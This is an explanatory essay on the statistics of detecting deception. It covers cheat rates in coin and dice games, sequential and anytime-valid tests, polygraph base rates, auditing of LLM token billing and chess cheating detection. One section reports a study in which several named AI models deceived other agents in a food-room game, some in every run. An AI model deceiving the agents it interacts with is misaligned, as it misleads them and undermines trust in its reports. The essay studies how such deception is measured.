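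Researchers who want to measure individuals usually ask for many rounds in one sitting. Harmon lists several ways they have scored the results. Hanna and Wang, who studied dishonesty and selection into public service in India, used the total number of reported dice points, among other measures. Barfort and colleagues, also studying public service, introduced the cheat rate and noted that its measurement error shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

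Harmon's estimator of the cheat rate works for any game with two outcomes. If an honest player wins with probability p and the participant reports wins in a share w of her rounds, her estimated cheat rate is

(w − p) / (1 − p).

The numerator is her surplus of wins, and the denominator is the share of rounds that she lost and could lie about. For a fair coin, the ratio is 2w − 1, as described earlier.

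If the rounds are independent, the standard deviation of the estimate over K rounds is √((1 − c²)/K), so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

| Tosses per person | Standard deviation, honest player | Standard deviation, c = 0.5 | Share of a true relationship that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 9% |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 67% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 91% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 98% |

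The last column concerns the common practice of using people's dishonesty in these games to predict something else about them. Luck in the estimates makes any such relationship look weaker than it is. On average, a regression on the estimated cheat rate recovers only a fraction of the true slope. That fraction is the variance of people's real cheat rates divided by the variance of the estimates. The figures assume that real cheat rates have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3. With one toss per person, the regression recovers on average less than a tenth of the true slope, and recruiting more people does not correct this.

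Harmon's remedy is to split each person's rounds into two sets and estimate their cheat rate separately from each. If the sets are far enough apart, luck in one is unrelated to luck in the other, so any correlation between the two estimates reflects real differences between people. Using both estimates in a regression removes the bias. The method needs at least two rounds per person, and it corrects the relationship across the group without making any individual's estimate more precise.

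Making wins rarer for honest players also helps here. If only a six on a die wins, the estimate for an honest player has a standard deviation of 0.1 after 20 throws. Reaching the same precision with a coin takes 100 tosses.

When players report the number on the die instead of a win or a loss, Harmon proposes measuring how much they exaggerate on average, which is their mean report minus 3.5. This estimate also becomes more precise with more rolls, but it combines how often players lie with how much they exaggerate when they do. In one of his examples, one player adds one to every roll below six, and another always reports a one as a six but otherwise tells the truth. The first lies on five rolls in six and the second on one in six. Both report no ones, twice the honest share of sixes, and the usual share of everything else, so no number of reports can distinguish them.

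### What 49 runs can show

A recent test of AI language models shows how precise an estimated rate of deception is at a typical sample size. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) placed four models in a game with four rooms. Three rooms hold food, which is worth more to an agent who does not have to share it, and an agent who enters the fourth loses a point. Only one agent learns which room that is. Nobody tells it to deceive the others, but it can gain by keeping them away from the food. The researchers tested eight models as the informed agent, for 49 runs each.

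GPT-5.6 Terra behaved deceptively in 6% of its runs, with a 95% interval of 2% to 17%. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 did so in every run, each with an interval of 93% to 100%. These are Wilson intervals, which contain every underlying rate that is plausible given the observed count. The more familiar method of adding and subtracting two standard errors works badly near 0% and 100%. For a model that deceived in all 49 runs, it would give an interval of zero width, as though the rate were known exactly.

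Forty-nine runs are enough to distinguish a model that rarely deceives in this game from one that nearly always does, but barely enough to detect smaller differences. Claude Sonnet 5 deceived in 59% of its runs and GLM-5.2 in 78%, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. With ten times as many runs and the same 6% rate, the interval for GPT-5.6 Terra would narrow to about 4% to 9%.

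The measured rate of deception also depends on what counts as deception, which more runs would not settle. Casey and colleagues use a broad definition that includes staying silent while another agent heads for the bad room. Grok 4.6 did this, or endorsed a plan that put another agent there, in 69% of its runs. Without that category, its measured rate would be 31% instead of 100%, a difference much larger than the sampling error. The researchers report each category separately so that readers can apply a narrower definition.

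The rates are also specific to this game. When the researchers told all the agents that one of them knew which room was bad, GPT-5.6 Sol went from deceiving in 90% of its runs to none. Another thousand runs of the original version would have measured the 90% rate more precisely but would not have shown this drop.

### Records with no incidents

Observers often watch for a long time and see nothing incriminating. If an agent does something incriminating on a share r of occasions, and the occasions are independent, the probability of a clean record of length n is (1 − r)^n. That probability falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Any higher rate would produce at least one incident more than 95% of the time, so 3/n serves as a 95% upper bound on the rate. This is called the rule of three.

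After 300 occasions with no observed deception, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of deception is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%. The probability that the true rate is below the bound isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how plausible each rate was beforehand. The bound covers only incidents that the observer would have noticed, so an agent who lies every day without being caught would also have a clean record.

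How far a clean record should reduce suspicion depends on how often a deceiver would slip. Suppose an observer initially puts the probability of deception at 10%, honest agents never slip, and a deceiver slips visibly on 1% of occasions. The likelihood ratio for 300 clean occasions is 0.99^300, or about 0.05, which cuts the probability of deception to about 0.5%. If a deceiver slips on only 0.01% of occasions, the ratio is 0.97, and the probability stays near 9.7%. Reducing it to 1% would take about 240 clean occasions at the 1% slip rate and 24,000 at the 0.01% rate.

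Honest mistakes weaken the evidence further. If honest agents do something that looks like a slip on 0.5% of occasions, and deceivers do so on 1%, then 300 occasions without a slip lower a 10% probability of deception only to about 2.4%. A visible slip would only double the odds of deception, whereas it would prove deception if honest agents never slipped.

The number of observations needed also depends on whether most agents are honest. Pensia and colleagues compare two versions of a problem in which one kind of agent never slips and the other slips on a share s of occasions. Suppose s is 1% and one agent in a hundred is deceptive. Calling everyone honest would be wrong 1% of the time, and watching each agent on 230 occasions and flagging anyone who slips cuts this to 0.1%. If instead one agent in a hundred is honest, calling everyone deceptive would also be wrong 1% of the time, but cutting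 this to 0.1% takes 687 occasions. More are needed because there are many more deceptive agents who could have a clean record by luck.

In practice, the observer seldom knows how often a deceiver would slip, and a deceiver who knows she is being watched may slip less than usual. Suppose the 10% suspicion is split equally between careless deceivers, who slip on 1% of occasions, and careful ones, who slip on 0.01%. After 300 occasions without a slip, the total suspicion is about 5.4%, nearly all of it on the careful kind, and after 3,000 it is still 4.0%.

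## Testing while the record is still growing

The 23-toss test wrongly flags 4.7% of honest players if the observer checks the reports once, after the last toss. An observer who sees the reports arrive one at a time may want to check sooner. If she applies a 5% test after every toss and flags a player at the first significant result, which can come as early as the fifth toss, she will have flagged 11.3% of honest players by toss 23.

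### Repeated looks

Medical researchers met this problem early, because doctors don't want to keep giving patients a treatment that is plainly worse. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, surveyed the investigators of 40 cancer trials. Thirty-three of them had analysed results while the trial was still running, and most had no agreed rule for stopping. He also tabulated how often two equally good treatments would appear to differ at least once if researchers tested the results at the 5% significance level several times, at even intervals.

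| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

Ten independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Ten successive tests of a growing record would do so less often, because each test reuses the data from the earlier ones.

If the observer keeps testing indefinitely, this overlap no longer protects honest players from a false alarm. Suppose the observer tests after 100 tosses, then after 10,000, then after a million. Nearly all of the data is new each time, so each look is almost a fresh test with its own 5% chance of a false alarm. Over infinitely many such looks, a false alarm is practically certain.

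After n tosses, an honest player's wins minus losses have a standard deviation of √n, so a 5% test flags her when the difference exceeds about 1.645√n. *The multiply iterated law of the iterated logarithm* (2026) discusses the boundary √(2n ln ln n), which a fair game crosses infinitely often. Beyond about 50 tosses, this boundary is higher than the test's threshold, so an honest player who is tested after every toss will eventually be flagged. The double logarithm grows extremely slowly, which is why even 1,000 looks produce a false alarm only about half the time.

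One remedy is to make each look stricter. Pocock calculated that the overall false-positive rate stays at 5% if the observer uses a significance level of 1.58% at each of five looks, or 1.06% at each of ten. *Sequential Analysis*, a textbook chapter, describes alternatives that are very strict at first and almost as lenient as an ordinary test at the last look. In most of these schemes, the observer must fix the number and timing of the looks in advance. Alpha spending is more flexible and lets her change the schedule, but only for reasons unrelated to the results so far. An observer who looks again because the player has just had a suspicious run of wins breaks that condition.

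### Wald's two thresholds

During the Second World War, a US Navy captain doubted the Navy's rule of firing a fixed number of test rounds to compare two designs of ordnance. QuantEcon's *Bayesian versus Frequentist Decision Rules* recounts how the problem reached statisticians at Columbia University, where Abraham Wald solved it with the sequential probability ratio test. This is a *sequential test*, which the observer updates after each observation and may stop as soon as there is enough evidence. The US authorities considered it so useful that they restricted his 1943 report until the war ended.

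In the coin game, the observer first chooses a false positive rate α and a share β of cheats that she is willing to miss. From these she sets two thresholds for the likelihood ratio:

upper = (1 − β)/α, lower = β/(1 − α).

With both error rates at 1%, the thresholds are 99 and 1/99. The ratio starts at 1. For c = 0.5, the observer multiplies it by 1.5 after each reported win and by 0.5 after each reported loss. She flags the player if the ratio reaches 99, clears her if it falls to 1/99, and otherwise asks for another toss. Twelve straight wins are enough to flag a player, and seven straight losses are enough to clear one. A player with fifteen wins in twenty tosses has a ratio of about 13.7 and would usually have to continue.

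The upper threshold limits false accusations because a cheat is at least 99 times as likely as an honest player to produce any given record that ends there. The same ratio holds when the probabilities of all such records are added up, so the share of cheats the test flags is at least 99 times the share of honest players it flags. It cannot flag more than 100% of cheats, so it flags at most about 1% of honest players. The same argument in reverse limits the share of cheats it clears.

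Wald also found a simple approximation for the average length of the test. On average, the total weight of evidence when the test stops equals the average number of tosses times the average evidence per toss. For a cheat, the log-odds finish 4.6 up in 99% of tests and 4.6 down in the other 1%, an average gain of 4.5. At 0.131 per toss, that takes about 34 tosses. For an honest player, whose log-odds fall by 0.144 per toss, it takes about 31. The real averages are about two tosses longer, because the last toss usually carries the ratio a little past the threshold.

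A fixed-length test needs 80 tosses to achieve the same error rates. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same two error rates has a lower average length than the sequential test, whether the player is a cheat or honest. The sequential test saves tosses by stopping early on players whose records are already clear, while a fixed-length test keeps collecting reports from them.

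In exchange, the observer can't know in advance when the test will end. It has no maximum length, and about 4% of players of either kind would still be undecided after 80 tosses. The test is also efficient only against the cheat rate it assumes. If someone cheats at a rate of about 0.26, the evidence favours neither verdict on average, so the test would take a mean of about 80 tosses and could easily reach either verdict.

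Stopping early also distorts estimates of how often a player cheats. Harmon's formula gives a cheat rate of 1 for any player flagged after twelve straight wins, even if her real rate is 0.5. An observer who also wants to estimate the rate should keep recording after the test ends.

### Evidence that holds up whenever one stops

Wald's upper threshold protects honest players even without the lower one, because their likelihood ratios average exactly 1 however long the record is. An *e-value* is a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the agent is honest. At most one honest player in twenty can have an e-value of 20 or more, because a larger share would alone push the average above 1.

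Ville's inequality extends that argument from a single look to any number of looks. The probability that an honest player's running evidence *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α, so a threshold of 20 gives a false positive rate of at most 5%, whenever and for whatever reason the observer stops.

Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, explain such results through betting. Suppose a gambler starts with one dollar and, before each report, bets half her money at even odds that it will be a win. A win multiplies her money by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5, so her wealth always equals the likelihood ratio for c = 0.5. Against an honest player the game is fair, and no rule for when to quit can raise her average wealth above one dollar. If she plans to quit at 20 dollars, her chance of getting there against an honest player is therefore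 at most one in twenty. Against a c = 0.5 cheat, her wealth tends to grow exponentially.

The three rules below all use a 5% level, but they treat the players differently.

| Rule | Honest players flagged by toss 23 | Cheats (c = 0.5) flagged by toss 23 | Honest players flagged if watching never ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% test, once at toss 23 | 4.7% | 80% | Does not apply |
| 5% test after every toss | 11.3% | 86% | 100% |
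| Flag when the ratio reaches 20 | 2.5% | 61% | About 4% |

Being able to look at any time reduces the test's power somewhat in a short record. The last rule takes about 32 tosses to flag 80% of cheats. Its average time to flag a cheat is close to ln 20 divided by 0.131, or 23 tosses, which agrees with a general result in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (2026). The rule never formally clears anyone, so if the player is honest, the observer has to decide for herself when to stop.

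By toss 23, the rule has used only half of its 5% allowance. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how an observer who commits to a maximum length can use a lower threshold and still stop early. If she then watches longer than she planned, she may lose the guarantee.

A gambler who assumes the wrong cheat rate still rarely accuses honest players, but she may lose nearly all her money against someone who cheats only occasionally. She can protect herself by dividing her initial dollar among many possible cheat rates and adding up the winnings. This amounts to averaging the likelihood ratios, and a weighted average of e-values is also an e-value. With 550 wins in 1,000 tosses, the average likelihood ratio over all cheat rates from 0 to 1 was 12, so she would not yet flag the player.

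### The Bayesian view of stopping

Suppose two observers see the same player report 16 wins in 23 tosses. One planned to test only at the end. The other applied a 5% test after every toss and would have stopped as soon as a result was significant. Under the ordinary rules of significance testing, the first can flag the player at the 5% level but the second cannot, although they saw the same behaviour.

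Many Bayesians find this absurd. The likelihood ratio for c = 0.5 is 5.1 in both cases, so two observers with the same base rate should reach the same posterior probability. Anscombe (1963), in *Sequential Medical Trials*, argued that Neyman–Pearson error rates are inappropriate for interpreting data and that researchers should follow the likelihood principle instead. Under this principle, an observer's reasons for stopping matter only if they carry information about the player.

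An observer who waits for a high posterior probability has less room to exploit chance than one who waits for a significant result. With a base rate of 10%, she needs a likelihood ratio of 891 to reach a 99% posterior probability of deception. By Ville's inequality, at most one honest player in 891 will ever reach that ratio.

Ville's inequality limits false accusations whatever the base rate is. The posterior probability is the chance that a flagged player is a cheat, which is usually what the observer wants to know, but it is only accurate if she has the base rate right. If she assumes that half of all players are cheats when only one in a hundred is, she will stop at a ratio of 99, and only about half of the players she considers 99% certain to be cheats will be cheats.

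A Bayesian also needs a reason to stop, such as a penalty for each further observation. In one QuantEcon simulation, the penalty is 1.25 units for each draw and 100 for a wrong verdict. The best policy is to continue until the probability of one of the two hypotheses falls to 5% or rises to 94.5%. Fixing the number of draws in advance can never do better on average than the best policy of this kind.

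### Auditing token counts

Language model providers usually charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. The customer sees the text but cannot check how many tokens the model generated, because the same text can be divided in several ways. A provider could report "Morocco" as three tokens when the model had generated it as one, and charge for the extra two. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, designed a sequential test to detect this misreporting.

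The auditor sends the provider a series of prompts. For each answer, she sees the tokens the provider reports, but not the tokens the model generated. She can access the model's next-token probabilities and use them to estimate how many tokens the model would use, on average, to write exactly that text. The evidence E from one answer is the reported number of tokens minus this estimate. If the provider is honest, E is sometimes positive and sometimes negative but averages zero.

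The running evidence M starts at 1, and after each answer the auditor updates it:

new M = old M × (1 + λE).

The weight λ corresponds to the gambler's stake. It was 0.07 for one of the Llama models, so an answer two tokens above the estimate multiplies M by 1.14, and an answer one token below it multiplies M by 0.93. For an honest provider, M stays at 1 on average. The auditor flags the provider once M exceeds 1/α, and Ville's inequality guarantees a false positive rate of at most α.

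This guarantee requires an unbiased estimate of the normal token count and a λ small enough that M can never become negative. Artola Velasco and colleagues collected 400 values of E from honest reporting and set λ 10% below the largest value that would have kept M from becoming negative with all of them. They had to assume that a dishonest provider would leave the text unchanged, but they did not need to know how it would inflate its counts.

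In tests on simulated providers with models from the Llama, Gemma and Ministral families, the audit caught every misreporting policy within about 70 answers at α = 5%. It raised no false alarms in 150 audits of honest providers for each model, each lasting up to 100 answers. By the rule of three, the false positive rate for each model is therefore probably below 2%.

Detection was much faster when the provider inflated its counts more. The dishonest policies split one, two or three tokens per answer. If every answer in the Llama audit showed exactly one surplus token, M would pass 20 after 45 answers. With two surplus tokens it would take 23 answers, and with three, 16. Real answers vary around the average, which slows the growth of M. Detection time was less predictable when the provider split tokens only if the result looked plausible, and some of those audits took considerably longer than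 others.

With a constant λ, the proof that the audit will detect misreporting requires the overcharging to be large enough compared with the normal variation in E, although the abstract says detection is always guaranteed. Below that level, M can shrink on average even when the provider is cheating. A second version, in which λ falls in proportion to 1/n, eventually catches any steady overcharging, but it can be extremely slow. Starting from λ = 0.07, with an average of one surplus token per answer, it would need roughly 10^18 answers.

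Like the coin game, the audit detects an excess without establishing intent. A billing error that consistently overcounted tokens would trigger it as well.

### Choosing what to check next

An observer may also want to choose her next observation based on the last one. After catching a contradiction about money, for example, she might check more statements about money. The share of false statements in her sample then becomes a poor estimate of how often the person lies in general. A sequential test can still be valid if she fixes each bet before seeing the result, because she still cannot profit on average when the person is honest.

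*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to finding where an AI system performs poorly, though not to detecting deception. The auditor bets that the system performs below some standard on a particular kind of case, examines one such case, and then decides where to bet next. If her winnings reach 1/α, she can reject the claim that the system meets the standard on every sizeable group of cases.

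One experiment audited a language model that extracted social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The automated auditor was not told the categories but learned to concentrate on those with low agreement. In a separate experiment with simulated failures, an auditor who knew in advance where to look needed only 15 to 25 observations.

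A system can also pass an audit because the auditor looked in the wrong places. Zhou and colleagues therefore run a second test, of the claim that the auditor's own strategy will eventually find a failure. Rejecting this claim means the system has passed that particular audit. They prove that no valid test of this claim can do better than chance until the auditor has used up a search budget chosen in advance. An auditor can find a fault quickly but must do a minimum amount of searching before a pass is credible, and even then the pass is weak evidence if the search was poor. In their simulations, auditors who followed a plan fixed in advance often passed systems that had a failure.

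### Testing without a model of the deceiver

The tests described so far look for something specific, such as extra wins or surplus tokens. An observer who doesn't know how an agent might deceive can instead describe how an honest agent would behave and test whether the record fits. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies a similar idea to repeated games by monitoring whether the players depart from a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could gain by changing only her own.

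*Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) developed a more general test. The observer's hypothesis gives a probability for each action the agent might take next, given everything that has happened so far. At every step, the algorithm records the agent's real action and draws imaginary actions from the hypothesis. It then scores how well the real and imaginary sequences fit the hypothesis. If the real sequence scores very differently from the imaginary ones, the algorithm rejects the hypothesis.

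An observer who chooses a score is still guessing what kind of departure to expect, and the choice matters a great deal. One of their scores compares the probability of each action with that of the most likely action. It would be useless in the coin game, because an honest player is equally likely to report a win or a loss, so every report would get the maximum score. Another score compares how often the agent takes each action with how often the hypothesis predicts it. This would work well in the coin game, but it did badly in their experiments with random behaviour, where right and wrong hypotheses predicted the same frequencies in the long run.

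The test was often close to 100% accurate when behaviour was random and the score was suitable. Accuracy here is the share of the 10,000 steps in each interaction at which the algorithm was right, so it does not measure how reliable the test is at any given length. An accuracy of 95% could mean that the algorithm was wrong for the first 500 steps and right after that. With one combination of scores, the algorithm needed more steps to reject a wrong hypothesis when the agent had 20 possible actions than when it had two.

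The algorithm also runs an ordinary 1% test at every step, so an observer who made an accusation the first time the test rejected the hypothesis would again face the problem of repeated looks. Even a test that is right at 99% of steps on average can raise a false alarm at some point in most interactions.

Results were more mixed when agents adapted to each other. The algorithm usually accepted correct hypotheses but often failed to reject wrong ones. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy explain that if a hypothesis is wrong only about how an agent would respond to a move its partner never makes, the error will not show up in a record of any length. When they made the partner act at random, the agents faced a wider range of situations and the test improved markedly, although it was still unreliable for agents controlled by neural networks. Some of those networks behaved so similarly that distinguishing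 them would have taken far more evidence.

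## Rare deceivers and false alarms

Suppose 10,000 people play the coin game and ten of them cheat at c = 0.5. The 23-toss test, with 80% power and a 4.7% false positive rate, would flag about eight of the cheats and 470 honest players. Only 1.7% of the flagged players would be cheats. Someone who knows only those two rates will probably expect a much higher figure. Psychologists use the term *base-rate neglect* for the mistake of judging from a test result while ignoring how rare the condition is.

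### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, ten of whom are spies. All 10,000 take a polygraph test, which measures heart rate and other bodily responses during questioning. Examiners can set the threshold for failing low enough to catch most spies, or high enough to spare most loyal employees.

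| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to limit false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Share of failing employees who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Share of passing employees who are spies | 0.02% | 0.08% |
| Likelihood ratio of a failed test | 5 | 51 |

The first two rows are the Council's figures, and the others follow from them. With the low threshold, about 200 loyal employees fail for every spy who fails. A failed test is still evidence of spying, since it multiplies the odds by five. If half the employees were spies, 83% of those who failed would be spies. With one spy in a thousand, the odds after a failed test are only about 1 to 200.

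The high threshold classifies more than 99.5% of the employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. Declaring every employee loyal without any testing would be correct in 99.9% of cases. When deceivers are rare, the share of correct verdicts is a poor measure of how well a test finds them.

These figures assume a better test than the polygraph. The National Research Council assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90% of the time. The median in the laboratory data the Council reviewed was 0.86, and the Council thought such studies overestimate accuracy in practice. It concluded that if agencies screen employees with the polygraph at all, a failed test should lead only to a detailed investigation. Doctors can often follow a crude screening test with a more accurate one, but the Council knew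 of no such follow-up for the polygraph.

### What rarity costs in observations

A longer record can make up for a low base rate, provided that the observations are independent. When the base rate b is small, the starting odds are close to b and the starting log-odds are close to ln b. Making deceivers ten times rarer therefore lowers the starting log-odds by ln 10, or about 2.3. Each toss by a player who cheats at c = 0.5 adds 0.131 to the log-odds on average, so the observer needs 2.3/0.131, or about 18, more tosses. Another tenfold drop in the base rate would require about 18 more.

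| Base rate | Average number of tosses to reach 99%, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 52 |
| 1 in 100 | 70 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 88 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 106 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 141 |

Planned tests show a similar pattern. Among the 10,000 players in the first example, the 59-toss test would flag about eight cheats and, with a false positive rate of 0.08%, about eight honest players. The 36 extra tosses raise the share of cheats among flagged players from 1.7% to about 50%.

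Rarity is therefore a smaller obstacle than a low cheat rate. Each tenfold fall in the base rate adds about 460 tosses at c = 0.1, compared with 18 at c = 0.5. An observer needs fewer tosses to identify a one-in-a-million player who cheats on half her losses than a one-in-a-hundred player who cheats on a fifth of them.

Results from repeated tests are not necessarily independent. If polygraph results were independent, five failures in a row at the low threshold would multiply the odds that an employee is a spy by about 3,100, raising the probability from 0.1% to 76%. But anxiety about the test can produce the responses that examiners associate with lying, and a loyal employee who is anxious during one test will probably be anxious during the next. If the same 1,598 loyal employees failed every time, the share of spies among the repeat failures would never exceed 0.5%.

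A different kind of check, with different weaknesses, could add more. The Council saw good theoretical reasons to combine screening methods in sequence, as doctors do, but found no serious studies of this approach for detecting deception.

### The most suspicious record in a crowd

An observer who screens many players will look hardest at the most suspicious record, and how suspicious it looks depends partly on how many players she screened. The table shows the median highest number of wins in groups of honest players who each toss a coin 100 times.

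| Honest players screened | Typical highest number of wins | Likelihood ratio of that record, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 66 | 24 |
| 10,000 | 69 | 660 |
| 100,000 | 71 | 5,900 |
| 1,000,000 | 74 | 160,000 |

An honest player has less than a one-in-a-million chance of winning 74 or more of 100 tosses, but in a group of a million honest players, it is more likely than not that at least one will.

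If an observer applies a test with false positive rate α to N honest players, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − α)^N. For a thousand players and α = 0.1%, this chance is 63%. Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons. The observer has to lower α to about 0.005% to keep the chance of any false alarm among a thousand players at 5%. By the sample-size formula, a test with 80% power at c = 0.5 then needs about 85 tosses per player, compared with 23 at α = 5%. For a million players it needs about 147, so the number of tosses per player again grows with the logarithm of the number of players.

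An observer who uses the correct base rate does not need a separate correction for the number of players searched. Suppose one player in 10,000 cheats at c = 0.5. A player with 74 wins in 100 then has about a 94% probability of being a cheat, even if the observer found her by searching a million records. On average, those records would include about 100 cheats, nine of them with exactly 74 wins, and about 0.5 honest players with the same score. It would be a mistake to pick out the most extreme of a million records and then assign that player a base rate of, say, 50%, as though other evidence had already made her a suspect.

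When the base rate is unknown, the observer can instead limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of her accusations that are false. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to finding patterns in the behaviour of AI models. One language model proposes and tests many hypotheses about another, for example that it produces long summaries more often than a stated rate. With existing methods, between 40% and 95% of the claimed patterns were false.

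Their first remedy uses e-values, the measures of evidence from sequential testing. With K hypotheses and a target false discovery rate of α, the observer may accept the k strongest if the weakest of them has an e-value of at least K/(kα). In a screening of 1,000 players with a 10% target, a single suspect needs an e-value of 10,000, but the observer can flag ten players together if each reaches 1,000. This rule keeps the false discovery rate at or below the target even when the e-values are related. In the experiments, the correction brought the rate close to the 10% target but reduced true discoveries by an average of 36% for the same number of queries.

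### Catching cheats in chess

Chess officials have to find rare cheats among many players. Chess programs, known as engines, play far better than any human, so a player who secretly receives moves from one has an enormous advantage. The International Chess Federation (FIDE)'s *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) approve only one statistical method for detecting such cheating, which the computer scientist Kenneth Regan developed.

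In *Arbiters Corner April 2025*, Regan (2025) explains his initial screening test by comparing each move to a coin toss, with the engine's top-ranked move as heads. A strong amateur rated near 2100 matches the engine on about 50% of moves. The expected share rises only from 39% to 61% across ratings from 1400 to 2800.

If moves are independent and the expected match rate is 50%, the standard deviation of the observed rate over n moves is 50/√n percentage points, which is 5 points after 100 moves and 2.5 after 400. Suppose a 2100-rated player takes one move in five from the engine and plays the rest herself. Her expected match rate is 60%, the same as for a cheater in the coin game with c = 0.2. This is two standard deviations above 50% after 100 moves, four after 400, and five after 625, or about 21 games if each supplies 30 scored moves.

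Raw match rates can mislead, because in some positions any competent player would find the engine's move. In 2006, Veselin Topalov's manager accused Vladimir Kramnik, Topalov's world championship opponent, of using a computer, partly because about 78% of Kramnik's moves in five games matched one engine's. FIDE's *Motivation*, which gives the reasoning behind two later cheating verdicts, rejects this comparison because most of those moves were forced. FIDE sanctioned both Topalov and his manager for unsubstantiated accusations.

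Regan's full test therefore estimates how likely a player of a given rating would be to choose each legal move in each position, so matching an obvious move counts for very little. The test combines scores for matching the engine's move, for choosing moves that the engine rates equal to the best, and for how much worse the player's moves were than the best ones. The result is a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the player exceeded expectations. Since moves in a game are not fully independent, the slides *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* describe lowering the z-scores by 10–15% and checking the adjustment on millions of resampled sets of games.

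| z-score | Honest records that reach it by chance | Use under FIDE's 2024 regulations |
|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 1 in 160 | Can support other evidence |
| 4.25 | 1 in 94,000 | Enough alone for online chess |
| 5.00 | 1 in 3.5 million | Enough alone for chess in person |

The threshold is higher for in-person games because cheating there is rarer. Regan (2024), in *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation*, estimates that one player in 5,000 to 10,000 cheats in person, compared with one in 50 to 200 online. He considers a z-score of 3.54, which about one honest record in 5,000 would reach. Even if every cheater scored that high, the probability that a player with this score had cheated would be only 33% to 50% in person, but 96% to 99% online.

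The number of false alarms also depends on how many players are tested. Regan estimates that FIDE events with prizes produce nearly 100,000 player records a year. About three honest records a year should reach a z-score of 4 by chance, but a score of 5 should occur only about once in 35 years. In 2023, his screening test gave the equivalent of a 5 to a player rated in the 1400s who had won only four points from nine games. The screening test is cruder than his full test, and Regan warns against using it to judge anyone.

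According to the regulations, the online threshold corresponds to odds of about 1,000 to 1 against fair play. With Regan's base rates, the odds are between 470 and 1,900 to 1 online, and between 350 and 700 to 1 in person. These odds assume that every cheat would score above the threshold. If only one in ten did, such a score would be a tenth as strong as evidence of cheating, and the odds in person would be between 35 and 70 to 1.

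A much lower score is useful when officials have another reason for suspicion. Suppose one player in 10,000 cheats, and an arbiter sees a player behave in a way that is 1,000 times as likely from a cheat as from an honest player. The probability that this player is cheating is then about 9%. If half of all cheats reach a z-score of 2.50 and this player does too, the probability rises to about 89%.

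Ivan Tetimov's case, one of the first two in which FIDE used statistical evidence, combined statistics with arbiters' observations. Arbiters at a tournament in 2014 saw him hold his thumb over his left ear for two hours, and he refused to let them finish an inspection when they reached that ear. He said he had felt offended and had misunderstood the consequences. His z-score was 4.71. FIDE found him guilty in 2017 and banned him for two years, adding that without the statistics it might not have been certain enough to convict. Under the current rules, a z-score of 4.71 would not be enough on its own for an in-person game.

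### Statistics as the only evidence

Once a player's score passes the threshold and FIDE starts proceedings, its regulations presume that she cheated unless she proves otherwise. The choice of threshold is a judgement. An earlier set of slides on the method, *Statistics and Analytics in Chess*, requires a score above 5 for a case based on statistics alone, but adds that 4.75 or 4.5 might be enough. An honest player is more than ten times as likely to exceed 4.5 as to exceed 5. Regan resists the idea of automatic verdicts because the bell curve has no sharp boundary between innocence and guilt.

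The test also depends on the rating officials use for the player. Young players often improve faster than their ratings, and the pandemic widened this gap by freezing official ratings. If the expected match rate rises steadily with rating, a player who is 300 points stronger than her official rating will match the engine about 5 percentage points more often than the test expects. That difference equals one standard deviation after 100 moves and nearly five after 2,500. Analysing more games would therefore strengthen a false accusation unless someone corrected the rating, as Regan tries to do for young players.

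Someone who cheats very rarely can escape the test. Regan found no anomalies in three years of games by Hans Niemann, whom Magnus Carlsen had suspected of cheating. According to ChessBase's *FIDE Ethics Commission fines Carlsen 10,000 euros*, the commission gave particular weight to this analysis, but it agreed with Carlsen that statistics would be very unlikely to expose a top grandmaster who cheated on only one move. Even for a 2100-rated player who took one move in every 30 from an engine, the expected z-score would reach 5 only after about 22,500 scored moves, or 750 games.

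False alarms also arise when people search records without a properly calibrated test. FIDE's *Case no. 12/2025* (2026) describes how the former world champion Kramnik spent two years publishing suspicions about online players, based mainly on winning streaks, accuracy scores and performance ratings. Experts consulted by FIDE's Fair Play Commission found that the streaks of Hikaru Nakamura, a player he had singled out, were consistent with normal play. One expert applied Kramnik's parameters to the top 50 blitz players on Chess.com and found that their streaks were also consistent with normal play.

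Kramnik maintained that his statistics were reliable and that FIDE had ignored his offers to cooperate. The Associated Press's *Chess federation suspends former world champion who accused Naroditsky of cheating* (2026) reports that FIDE suspended him for at least a year for making allegations without adequate evidence and that he plans to appeal.

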